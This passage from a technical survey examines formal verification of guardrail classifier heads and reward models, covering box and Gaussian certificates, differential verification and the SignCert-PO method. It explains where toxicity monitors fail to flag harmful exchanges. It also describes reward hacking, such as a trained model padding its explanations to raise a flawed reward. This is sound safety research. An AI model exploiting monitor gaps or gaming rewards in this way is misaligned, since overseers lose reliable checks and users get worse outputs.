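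Take w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, with h₁ in [1, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1]. The logit is lowest at the corner (1, 1), where it is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the score is 0.62. A monitor with τ = 0.5 therefore flags every point in the box. With τ = 0.7, the logit would have to exceed 0.85, so (1, 1) is a counterexample to the claim that the monitor flags the whole box. The highest logit, found by taking the larger product in each term, is 3.5.

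### Balls and rotated boxes

For a ball of radius ρ around a point m, the logit falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, so

lowest logit = w·m + b − ρ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. In the example, the centre of the box, (1.5, 0.5), has a logit of 2, and ‖w‖ = √5. A ball of radius 0.5 around it just fits inside the box and has a lowest logit of 0.88, which is a score of 0.71. A monitor with τ = 0.7 flags every point in this ball, although it misses part of the box. The largest ball around m that the monitor still flags has radius (w·m + b − t)/‖w‖, where t is the threshold on the logit scale. This is simply the distance from m to the decision boundary.

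The box formula can also be written as w·m + b − Σ|wᵢ|eᵢ, where m is the centre of the box and eᵢ is half its width in coordinate i. The sum can be very large in high dimensions. With 4,096 weights of equal size, the drop from the logit at the centre to the minimum logit is 64 times as large for a box of half-width ε as for a ball of radius ε, because the corners of the box are 64ε from its centre.

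Boxes also ignore correlations between coordinates. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) illustrates this with two neurons. A vector can lie within the usual range of each neuron and still fall well outside the region where the recorded vectors lie. Suppose the recorded states are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The smallest axis-aligned box around them includes (1, 3), where the example head gives a logit of −1.5. The smallest box rotated by 45 degrees is the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3), on which the lowest logit is 0.5.

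Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes in this way, adapting a construction from ANTONIO, a framework for verifying classifiers on reworded sentences. They use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular axes along which a set of points varies most, next most, and so on. If the columns of a matrix V are these axes, then

w·h = (Vᵀw)·(Vᵀh)

because rotating two vectors together leaves their product unchanged. The verifier rotates the weights along with the points and applies the same formula. The rotation changes which points the box contains, so it can change the verdict, but the bound remains exact for the new box.

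An earlier paper, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), also verified only the last layers, over a region built from recorded activations. Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. They proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, provided a run-time check finds every new activation inside the recorded region. Recording only each neuron's minimum and maximum often gave too loose a region, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

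### Three guardrail classifiers and their regions

Kezins and colleagues trained their own classifiers and did not test any deployed guardrail. They started from BERT, GPT-2 and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and trained on *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a safety dataset for guardrail models with a taxonomy of risks. For the verification, they focused on toxicity and used 10,000 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of hate speech.

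They considered two thresholds. The optimal one maximizes the share of harmful exchanges flagged minus the share of harmless ones flagged. The pessimistic one equals the lowest score of any harmful test exchange, so the classifier flags all of them. The table shows the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test exchanges. AUC is the probability that a random harmful exchange scores higher than a random harmless one.

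| Classifier | AUC | Optimal threshold | Harmful / harmless flagged | Pessimistic threshold | Harmful / harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.37 | 85 / 25 | 0.15 | 100 / 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 0.80 | 100 / 3 | 0.80 | 100 / 3 |
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.48 | 86 / 6 | 0.13 | 100 / 59 |

At the pessimistic threshold, GPT-2 and BERT flag most harmless exchanges, so a certificate at that threshold would be of little practical use.

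To build a region, Kezins and colleagues recorded the last hidden state that each classifier's head takes as input for every harmful exchange. They tried a single rotated box around all these vectors, a set of rotated boxes around clusters of them, and a Gaussian mixture. They found the clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and whose only required setting is a minimum group size. The final minimum sizes were 350 for GPT-2, 25 for Llama and 500 for BERT.

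Before verifying anything, they checked how well the regions generalise. They built the regions from 9,900 harmful exchanges, then measured what share of 100 held-out harmful exchanges fell inside (recall) and how well the regions excluded harmless ones (precision). GPT-2's single box had 83% recall and 56% precision. Llama's had 89% precision but only 23% recall, so even a successful proof over that box would not have covered 77% of new harmful exchanges from the same dataset. Clustering raised GPT-2's precision to about 65% and lowered its recall to about 61%. Llama's recall peaked at 28% with clustering, while its precision fell to about 64%. BERT's clustered boxes had almost perfect precision but always had lower recall than its single box.

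For the verification, Kezins and colleagues rebuilt the regions from all 10,000 harmful exchanges. Every box configuration had a counterexample for all three classifiers at both thresholds. They conclude that none of the classifiers gives a strict guarantee over the region of harm.

### Why the single boxes had to fail

A region's lowest score can't be higher than the score of any exchange inside it. The single box contains all 10,000 harmful exchanges, so any one of them that scores below the threshold is a counterexample. When Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on these exchanges, the lowest scores were 0.002 for GPT-2, 0.003 for Llama and 0.070 for BERT, all below both thresholds. Any single region containing all the exchanges would therefore have failed, whatever its shape.

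Kezins and colleagues take these low scores as evidence that the counterexamples do not arise merely because the regions are too loose. They are right about the single boxes, since each contains at least one actual exchange that the classifier misses. But an ordinary test on the same 10,000 exchanges would have led to the same conclusion without any box.

The failure at the pessimistic threshold was also predictable. That threshold is the lowest score among 100 harmful exchanges. If those 100 were a random sample of the 10,000, the sample had only a 1% chance of including the lowest-scoring one. On average, about 98 of the other 9,900 would score below the threshold.

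If every exchange had scored above the threshold, much of the proof would have followed immediately. The smallest convex region around a set of points consists of their weighted averages, and a linear head's logit for a weighted average is the same weighted average of the points' logits. A linear head that passes on all the points therefore passes on the whole region. Verifying a box tests something new only in the part of the box outside that region, and low scores there are not always mistakes. GPT-2's single box contained many harmless exchanges, which should score low.

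The clustered boxes are harder to judge. HDBSCAN can leave isolated points outside every cluster, so the lowest-scoring exchanges may not lie in any box. The paper also reports only one verdict per configuration, which shows that at least one box failed but not whether the others passed. A verdict for each box, with the share of held-out exchanges in the boxes that passed, would have been more informative.

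The verdict also depends on the labels, since a single disputed exchange can decide it. The paper prints two harmful exchanges that the classifiers missed. One pairs a prompt listing sexist remarks with a bland response about news articles. A guardrail that judges the prompt should flag this exchange, but one that judges only the response arguably should not.

### Certificates from Gaussian mixtures

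A Gaussian mixture has no hard edge that a single exchange can break. It is a probability distribution made of K bell-shaped components, fitted to the recorded hidden states. Each component has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the coordinates vary together. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so under one component the logit has mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The probability that it exceeds the logit threshold t is

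Φ( (w·μ + b − t) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below k. For several components, the verifier averages these probabilities using the components' weights.

In the two-coordinate example, let μ = (1.5, 0.5) and let each coordinate have a variance of 0.25, with no correlation. The logit then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.12, and 85% of the distribution lies above the threshold of 0.7. That share rises to 96% if the coordinates have a covariance of 0.2 and falls to 79% if the covariance is −0.2.

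These probabilities are exact for the fitted distribution, but nothing bounds the difference between that distribution and the real one. A result of 90% means that 90% of the fitted probability mass scores above the threshold. The share of actual harmful texts above the threshold may differ, and comparing the fitted mass with the test results shows how large the difference can be.

| Classifier | Components | Covariance | Fitted mass above optimal threshold | Harmful test exchanges above it | Fitted mass above pessimistic threshold |
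|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 | Full | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | Diagonal | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| BERT | 1 | Full | 55% | 86% | 100% |

If 20% of harmful exchanges scored below Llama's threshold, the chance that all 100 in a random test set would score above it is about two in ten billion, so the fitted distribution must be wrong for Llama, at least near the threshold. A likely reason is the diagonal covariance, which treats the coordinates within each component as uncorrelated. Kezins and colleagues used it because estimating a full covariance matrix requires far more recorded vectors than the hidden state has coordinates. They warn that a diagonal covariance may understate the spread of harmful activations, but as the small example shows, ignoring correlations can raise or lower the result.

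BERT's mixture has a single component, so its two certified shares, 55% at the optimal threshold and 100% at the pessimistic one, largely determine the fitted curve. The mean logit must be near 0 and the standard deviation at most about 0.75, so the average harmful exchange scores about 0.5, just above the optimal threshold of 0.48. The pessimistic threshold is 1.8 lower on the logit scale, a difference of more than two standard deviations, so nearly all of the fitted curve lies above it. Kezins and colleagues attribute BERT's low figure to a sparsely populated safety margin, but about 45% of the fitted mass lies between the two thresholds.

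With one component and a full covariance matrix, the fitted mean and variance of the logit are just the mean and variance of the 10,000 recorded logits, so the high-dimensional fit adds nothing. Counting how many of those logits exceed the threshold would answer the question directly, without assuming they follow a normal distribution, but the paper doesn't give this count.

### Why the best classifier was the hardest to enclose

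Llama had the highest AUC, but its boxes had the lowest recall. AUC depends only on the logit, and so on a single direction in the space of hidden states, whereas a box has to contain the harmful states in every direction. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, compared with 768 for the standard small versions of BERT and GPT-2.

Dimension alone explains much of the difference. Suppose the 9,900 recorded exchanges and a new one come from the same distribution. On any one coordinate, the new vector falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/9,901, or about 0.02%. If the coordinates are independent, the new vector has an 86% chance of staying inside all 768 ranges for GPT-2, but only a 44% chance of staying inside all 4,096 for Llama. GPT-2's single box has a recall of 83%, close to the estimated 86%. Llama's recall of 23% is well below the estimated 44%, perhaps partly because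 SVD fits the axes to the recorded vectors, so new vectors tend to lie further out along them.

Kezins and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that Llama's representations of harm are spread over a wide area, and that this may be why it is a strong classifier. They also list the large number of dimensions as a limitation of boxes. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training method.

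High dimension also explains how a Gaussian certificate can reach 80% or 90% when a box around the same data fails. In a Gaussian distribution with 4,096 coordinates, a typical point is about 64 standard deviations from the centre, counting all directions together. An ellipsoid that contains half the mass must extend that far in every direction, including the direction that lowers the logit. The lowest logit in the ellipsoid is therefore about 64 standard deviations below the mean logit, although hardly any of the mass has a logit more than five standard deviations below the mean.

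### Hidden states that no text produces

There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so the hidden states a classifier can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a worst corner of a box is almost certainly not one of them. Normalisation also makes many points of the box impossible. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain that nearly all current language models normalise the last hidden state. The common method, RMSNorm, rescales a vector with d coordinates to length √d. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γᵢ and may add a constant βᵢ. The results lie on the surface of an ellipsoid, or just inside it because of a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves a similar lemma for LayerNorm, the older method.

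In the two-coordinate example, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the reachable states lie on a circle of radius √2. The lowest-scoring corner of the box, (1, 1), is on that circle, but the highest-scoring corner, (2, 0), is not. The highest logit on the part of the circle inside the box is 2.33, below the 3.5 that the box formula gives.

The ellipsoid also yields a bound for every possible text. If the head reads the normalised state, then

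w·β + b − √d‖γ⊙w‖ ≤ logit ≤ w·β + b + √d‖γ⊙w‖

where γ⊙w multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The same formula gives a finite reward ceiling for any reward model of this form, whatever its backbone computes. But the range is wide. If ‖γ⊙w‖ = 1 and d = 4,096, the logit could be as much as 64 above or below the middle of the range. A verifier can intersect the solid ellipsoid with the box, which removes impossible corners and leaves a convex problem, but most of the remaining points still match no text.

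A counterexample vector that comes from a prompt can in principle identify that prompt, so Kezins and colleagues go too far in saying that it is fundamentally impossible to turn counterexample vectors back into prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone to future work. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, and it assumes real-valued arithmetic, while actual models use finite-precision numbers, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes.

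The methods that succeed in recovering text from hidden states need more information than a counterexample provides. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the hidden states at every position. It finds the first token by comparing the first state with the states that candidate tokens would produce, then repeats this for each later token. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, replaced this comparison with gradient descent and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer, again using the states at all positions. A verifier of the head returns only one vector, and if no text produces that vector, there is nothing to recover. To show that the monitor can actually fail, one would have to find a text whose hidden state lies anywhere in the part of the box below the threshold.

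### Linear probes and deeper heads

A linear probe has the same form as a linear head, so the same formula bounds its score at any layer. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, a collection of probes for several open models, includes logistic-regression probes for every layer, which compute exactly σ(w·h + b). Its datasets include AEGIS 2.0. In the middle layers, however, the activations a probe reads are often not normalised, and then the ellipsoid does not bound them.

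When a probe scores every token, the bound depends on how the monitor combines the scores. Suppose each token's activation has its own box. If the monitor averages the logits, its lowest output is the average of the tokens' lowest logits. If it takes the maximum logit, its lowest output is the largest of those lowest logits. Both values are exact for the chosen boxes. If it uses attention weights that change with the activations, the combined logit is not linear in the activations. It is still a weighted average, so it can't fall below the smallest of the tokens' lowest logits, but this bound may be loose.

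Small boxes around recorded activations have a clear meaning if they describe numerical variation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studies whether probes used as safety monitors are robust to such variation between runs of the same model. If each coordinate changes by at most ε, the logit changes by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). An operator can compare this bound with the logit's distance from the threshold to see whether the verdict on an exchange could flip. Unlike a box meant to represent harm, this box doesn't depend on a sample of harmful texts, but someone still has to establish ε for the deployed system.

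If the head has a hidden layer, there is no longer a single worst corner, because each hidden neuron reads all the coordinates and different neurons can have their extreme values at different corners. This is why adding the neurons' separate maxima overstated the true maximum in the two-neuron network from the earlier sections. The Gaussian formula no longer applies either, because the output of a ReLU is not Gaussian. One can still estimate the probability by sampling, but the result is statistical.

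The minimum logit over a box, which is the bound that detection requires, remains easy to compute exactly if the hidden neurons are ReLUs and the output weights are all non-negative. The logit is then a convex function of the hidden state, so a linear program can find its minimum. The maximum, needed to rule out false alarms, can still take exponential time in the worst case. With output weights of both signs, the minimum is hard in general too, and a verifier has to use relaxation and splitting. Verifying heads with one modest hidden layer may still be feasible, since α,β-CROWN decided every property of the small safeNLP classifiers. But those classifiers have only 30 inputs, while a head on a large language model takes thousands.

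## Bounds on reward differences and on the signs of policy updates

Preference training determines only the gaps between rewards, so the natural property to prove about a reward model is a bound on a difference. For two responses to the same prompt, with last hidden states h₁ and h₂, a linear head gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = w·(h₁ − h₂)

The difference is still linear, so the corner formula for linear heads gives its exact range over any box of differences h₁ − h₂.

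### Why two separate bounds are too loose

The head from the previous section has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Suppose h₁ lies in the same box, with coordinates in [1, 2] and [0, 1], so the first response's reward is between 0.5 and 3.5. Suppose also that h₁ − h₂ lies in [0.3, 0.5] in the first coordinate and [−0.1, 0.1] in the second. The second response's reward is then between −0.6 and 3.0. Subtracting the separate bounds shows only that the difference is at least 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5, which does not establish which response scores higher. Bounding the difference directly shows that it is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the first response always scores higher.

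The separate calculation pairs the lowest-scoring h₁ with the highest-scoring h₂, but these two never occur together. If the states could vary independently, that pair would be possible and the separate bounds would be exact, so bounding the difference directly helps only when something links the states, such as a shared prompt. A verifier loses this link if it runs the backbone twice and keeps only a box for each state. To preserve the link, it has to track the difference between the two runs through every layer.

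### Tracking two runs together

Differential verification compares two networks on the same input. *ReluDiff* (2020), an early tool, was developed because the single-network verifiers ReluVal and DeepPoly struggle to prove that two identical networks are the same. These verifiers relax each network separately, so the errors do not cancel. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) avoids this by bounding the difference between the networks at every layer, alongside the usual bounds on each. Relational verification applies the same idea to several runs of one network on different inputs.

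*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gain from tracking the difference between two runs, using the two-neuron network f from the earlier sections with both inputs now in [0, 1]. Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂ is never negative, only the second ReLU, applied to z₂ = x₁ − x₂, needs a relaxation. The paper replaces this ReLU with z₂/2 plus an error between 0 and 1. If two runs on the same input are relaxed separately, subtracting their outputs cancels the z₂/2 terms but not the errors, which leaves a difference between −1 and 1. (The tightest relaxation of this form would still leave −0.5 to 0.5.) A verifier that tracks the difference starts with 0 at the input and still has 0 at the output.

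Now let the inputs of the two runs differ by up to 0.1 in each coordinate, and write D(z) for the value of z in one run minus its value in the other. The separate ranges of f are [0, 2], so they allow D(f) to reach 2. But D(z₁) and D(z₂) are at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so D(f) ≤ 0.4. If D(z) ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, a linear relaxation also gives

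D(ReLU(z)) ≤ u/(u − l) · (D(z) − l)

The right-hand side for z₂ is ½D(z₂) + 0.1. Adding D(z₁), which passes through its ReLU unchanged, gives D(f) ≤ 1.5D(x₁) + 0.5D(x₂) + 0.1 ≤ 0.3. The true maximum of D(f) is 0.2.

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove such looseness by splitting on the sign of a difference. If D(z₂) ≥ 0, then D(ReLU(z₂)) ≤ D(z₂), so D(f) ≤ 2D(x₁) ≤ 0.2. If D(z₂) ≤ 0, then D(ReLU(z₂)) ≤ 0 and D(f) ≤ D(x₁) + D(x₂) ≤ 0.2. One split makes the bound exact here. In general, the sign of a difference does not determine whether either ReLU is on, so some looseness can remain after every possible split has been made, and the method is incomplete.

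The tool SABRE was tested on 817 problems, using networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. Each problem was to determine whether a slight change to the input, anywhere in a region, can change an output by more than a set amount. RaVeN, an earlier tool that tracks differences without splitting, settled 115. SABRE settled another 204, compared with 98 for the better of two variants that split on individual ReLUs, and 498 remained open. On one image classifier, splitting on individual ReLUs settled more problems than SABRE did, 31 against 23. This advantage came from problems with the smallest input differences, where the tracked differences are already narrow.

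Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, needs a way to describe pairs of nearby inputs. For an input with range c ± ρ and a maximum distance ε between the runs, it writes

x = c + (ρ − ε/2)s + (ε/2)t  and  x′ = c + (ρ − ε/2)s + (ε/2)t′

where s, t and t′ each lie in [−1, 1]. The shared variable s moves both inputs, while t and t′ move them separately. A machine-checked proof shows that these formulas produce exactly the pairs that lie in the range and differ by at most ε. They also solve a problem with input splitting. Cutting [0, 1] at 0.5 and keeping both inputs in the same half would omit the pair 0.49 and 0.52, so a proof of both halves would be unsound. TwoSafe halves the range of s, t or t′ instead, which produces overlapping parts and loses no pair.

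For an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs, TwoSafe took 1.4 seconds to prove that no classification made with more than 60% confidence changes when every input moves by up to 0.001. The previous tool for this property had handled at most 15 ReLUs. Proofs for an aircraft controller with only 300 ReLUs took longer, at 182 seconds for confidence above 99% and 6,742 seconds for confidence above 70%. At 60%, the tool timed out after two hours. The principle also extends to more than two runs. In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) report that linking the hidden layers of several runs is substantially more precise than linking only the inputs, as earlier verifiers did.

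A language-model reward model is far larger than any of these networks, but a decoder-only architecture helps because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Two runs with the same prompt therefore have the same hidden states at every prompt token, even if the prompt's embeddings range over a box. From the first token where the responses differ, the differences between hidden states can be as large as the states themselves. Tracking these differences should therefore help most when the responses are nearly identical.

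Verification could also compare two versions of one reward model, such as those before and after compression. If the new reward minus the old one always stays within an interval of width δ, both versions rank any two responses in the same order when their old rewards differ by more than δ.

### How far the head can change before an update reverses

Ono and colleagues work out how far the head's weights can move before a response's advantage changes sign, which would reverse its training update. They build on Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that draws K responses to a prompt and gives each the advantage

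A = r − (the group's mean reward) = w·(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the mean of the K hidden states. If the head's weights change from w to w + δ, the advantage becomes

A + δ·(h − h̄)

A change of length ‖δ‖ has the greatest effect when it points along h − h̄ or directly against it, and it then shifts A by ‖δ‖·‖h − h̄‖. The sign therefore cannot change while ‖δ‖ is smaller than

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

which Ono and colleagues call the certified sign-preservation radius. It has the same form as the distance from a hidden state to a monitor's decision boundary, with the weights and the hidden states exchanged.

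Since A = w·(h − h̄), the radius also equals ‖w‖·|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and h − h̄. The distance from the group's mean cancels, so for a fixed w the radius depends only on the direction of h − h̄. A response can have the highest reward in its group and still have a small radius if it lies far from the mean in a direction almost perpendicular to w.

To use the radius in training, their method, SignCert-PO, assumes that the head may be wrong by up to ε and takes the worst case for each response. Within that distance, the advantage can shrink by ε‖h − h̄‖, so the worst case is

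A · (1 − ε/Δ)

A response with advantage A = 0.3 at a distance of 6 from the mean has Δ = 0.05. For ε = 0.02, its weight is 0.6 and its advantage falls to 0.18. A response with the same initial advantage at a distance of 20 has Δ = 0.015 and a weight of −⅓. Its advantage becomes −0.1, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

Each response gets its own worst-case head, which is conservative because there may be no single head that is worst for all of them. Taking one worst case for the summed advantages would be uninformative, because the advantages in a group sum to zero for every head.

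In every batch, Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen fraction of responses has a radius below it, and those responses receive negative weights. The fraction was 40% in the best setting for one of their models. They do not estimate how wrong the head is, so the radii rank responses, and nothing establishes that a correct head lies within ε of the trained one.

### What is exact and what is approximate

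The formula for Δ is exact when the head is linear, the hidden states are fixed and the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. The original GRPO method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign, so Δ remains exact for this method, although Ono and colleagues offer only an approximate radius for it. The weight 1 − ε/Δ is no longer exact, because the standard deviation changes with the head too.

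Errors in a trained reward model can lie anywhere in the network, including the backbone. For a change to all the weights, Ono and colleagues approximate the advantage by a linear function and obtain

Δ_all ≈ |A| / ‖∇A‖

where ∇A is the gradient of the advantage with respect to every weight. Its squared length is ‖h − h̄‖² plus a non-negative term for the backbone. If the distance is 6 and the backbone's part of the gradient has length 8, the whole gradient has length 10, and for A = 0.3 the radius drops from 0.05 to 0.03. The head radius is never smaller than this estimate, so it can overstate how much change the whole model tolerates. The estimate isn't a certificate either, since nothing limits the error of the linear approximation. Computing it takes a separate gradient for every response, which used up the available memory even for fairly small reward models.

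They therefore tested whether the head radius, which takes little compute to calculate, predicts stability under wider changes. They had a one-billion-parameter Pythia model write eight summaries for each of 500 posts. They then added random noise to all the reward model's weights ten times, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the typical weight in each tensor, and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. In a separate test, they added noise to the input embeddings. The rank correlation between Δ and the rate of preserved signs was 0.72 for the weights and 0.67 for the embeddings. The correlation for the weights stayed stable during training.

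Δ thus helps identify which signs are fragile across the whole model. But random noise in a billion dimensions almost never points in the most harmful direction, and ten draws give little information about rare sign changes, so the correlations do not extend the certificate beyond the head.

### Effects on training

In the training experiments, a stronger "gold" model again replaced human judges. It labeled the proxy reward model's training data and compared the trained policy's responses with reference responses. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. TL;DR has 116,000 training prompts for summarizing Reddit posts. AlpacaFarm contains general instructions, and Ono and colleagues used 10,000 of them for training.

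The baselines include the starting policy and plain Dr.GRPO. UWO lowers the reward when three reward models disagree, BSPO discourages responses that the original policy would be very unlikely to produce, and AdvPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate based on the proxy's training data. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
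|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, BSPO is 12 points ahead of it and plain Dr.GRPO is slightly ahead. The differences for the 3B models are small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain is on Pythia 1B. An independent judge, Gemma-3-27B, also ranked SignCert-PO first there, although with a win rate of 43.7%.

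Most of that gain does not depend on the geometry of the hidden states. When Ono and colleagues weighted responses only by the size of the advantage, which discounts responses close to the group's average, Pythia 1B reached 54.3%. That accounts for 33 of the 39 points by which SignCert-PO beats Dr.GRPO. Stopping Dr.GRPO early would also have helped, since it peaked at 55.8% before declining.

The settings for every method were those that gave the highest win rate according to the gold model. A developer without such a model would have to guess, and the choice matters. Raising the share of responses that received negative weights from 10% to 40% increased the win rate from 20.3% to 60.0% on Pythia 1B, but lowered it from 66.0% to 60.1% on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The usual penalty for drifting from the original policy is also still necessary, since quality collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO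 when the penalty was very weak.

### A stable sign can be wrong

The radius measures how much the head would have to change before the sign flips. It is computed from the reward model alone, so a strongly learned error gets a large radius. Suppose a head has weights (4, 3) for length and accuracy. A padded, slightly inaccurate response differs from the group's mean by (1, −0.2), which gives A = 3.4 and a radius of Δ = 3.33. A short, accurate response differs from the mean by (−0.5, 1), which gives A = 1 and Δ = 0.89. If users value accuracy and not length, the sign is wrong for the padded response and correct for the accurate one, but the padded response's radius is almost four times as large.

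SignCert-PO helps when errors tend to have small radii. The toy problem that illustrates the method meets this condition by construction. Two of its eight possible actions exploit the reward model, and both have small radii because the proxy puts a weight of only 0.4 on the coordinates that mislead it and a weight of 1 on the reliable ones. On real summaries, responses with larger radii agreed more often with the gold model. But under SignCert-PO, the proxy ranked only about 60% of response pairs in the same order as the gold model, where guessing would give 50%.

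More accurate rankings need not produce a better policy. After 20 passes over the preference data, which overfitted the proxy, the most accurate setting of SignCert-PO ranked 69% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 60% for Dr.GRPO, but its win rate was 43%, compared with 64% for Dr.GRPO. These are single runs, but they weaken the paper's remark that the method does no harm when the reward model is already reliable. One possible reason, which Ono and colleagues list among their limitations, is that the sign ignores the size of an error, and one large error can change the signs of other responses by shifting the group's mean.

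A better formula for the radius could not close this gap. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar limit for training with automated checkers that accept every correct response and some incorrect ones. Two answer keys can both fit the checker's verdicts but disagree about which accepted responses are correct. Training proceeds identically under either key because only the verdicts affect it, so its complete record, including gradients and probabilities, can't reveal which key is right. The same reasoning applies to Δ, because changing what people want without changing the reward model changes neither A nor Δ.

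Average reward doesn't reveal the difference either. If the checker accepts 60% of responses and a tenth of those are wrong, 54% of all responses are accepted and correct. If acceptance rises to 80% but two fifths of the accepted responses are wrong, that share falls to 48%. Moya and colleagues show that the missing information can come from *audits*, which independently label some of the accepted responses. They derive a correction to training that makes accepted errors rarer and correct responses more common, provided it outweighs the checker's own pull towards errors. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed that trend.

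### When the policy leaves the region

SignCert-PO recomputes Δ for every new response, so the policy cannot move out of the range of its certificates. By contrast, a reward ceiling proved over a fixed region X limits the reward only of responses whose hidden states lie in X, and training can lead the policy to write responses outside X. If some response outside X scores above the ceiling, training will tend to move the policy towards it.

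The usual drift penalty doesn't keep the policy inside. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the original one. Suppose c is a ceiling on every response the policy can write, and r̄ is the original policy's average reward. Any policy that does at least as well as the original on this objective satisfies

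KL ≤ (c − r̄)/β

A universal ceiling thus limits the drift only weakly. With c − r̄ = 5 and β = 0.01, the value used in the Pythia 1B runs, the limit is 500. A divergence of ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 is enough for a policy to write only responses that the original produced once in a million attempts. To keep the limit below 13.8, β would have to be at least 0.36. If the ceiling covers only X, the limit does not hold, because a response outside X may score above c.

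Policies do drift this far in practice. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation runs, quality under Dr.GRPO peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then declined. As the divergence grew, the proxy's agreement with the gold model fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing.

A developer can extend the ceiling to all responses by checking each hidden state during training and giving a fixed low reward to any response whose hidden state is outside X. Capping r at c also guarantees a ceiling, without a proof. But a ceiling does not prevent exploitation, because a policy can raise its reward by lowering quality while staying below the ceiling.

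*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A four-billion-parameter language model explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and the true reward measured whether it cited the features that had determined the decision. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so citing irrelevant ones as well did not lower it. After 150 steps of training on that reward, it stood at 0.940 out of 1, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and one late example cited eight features where three decided the case. Training on the true reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

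A low maximum reward can also stop learning. Another flawed reward checked only whether the stated decision was right, and nearly every response soon earned the maximum of 1. As a result, in 137 of the 150 steps, all responses in a group had the same reward and every advantage was zero. Clipping a reward model's output would have the same effect once most responses reached the upper limit.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that the best predictor of the damage was how often a flawed reward ranked two explanations in the wrong order, measured before any training. The sufficiency reward misranked 21% of pairs. At the same rate of misranking, rewards that tended to score explanations too high did more damage than those that tended to score them too low. These effects had the same direction in other models and training set-ups, but not the same size. A misranking violates preference order, so a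 proof about reward differences could rule it out over a region, but only where someone has independently established which response is better.

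## How attention, normalisation and depth limit proofs through the whole model

A certificate for a head or for a reward difference starts from a region of hidden states. To cover prompts and responses, a verifier has to propagate bounds from the token vectors through every layer of the backbone. Each transformer layer has an *attention* block, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A *residual connection* adds each block's output to its input, and *normalisation* rescales the hidden states at set places in the network.

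A feed-forward block with ReLUs is an ordinary small network, so the relaxations from the earlier sections apply to it directly. Attention needs more. From each token's hidden state the model computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The score of token j for token i is

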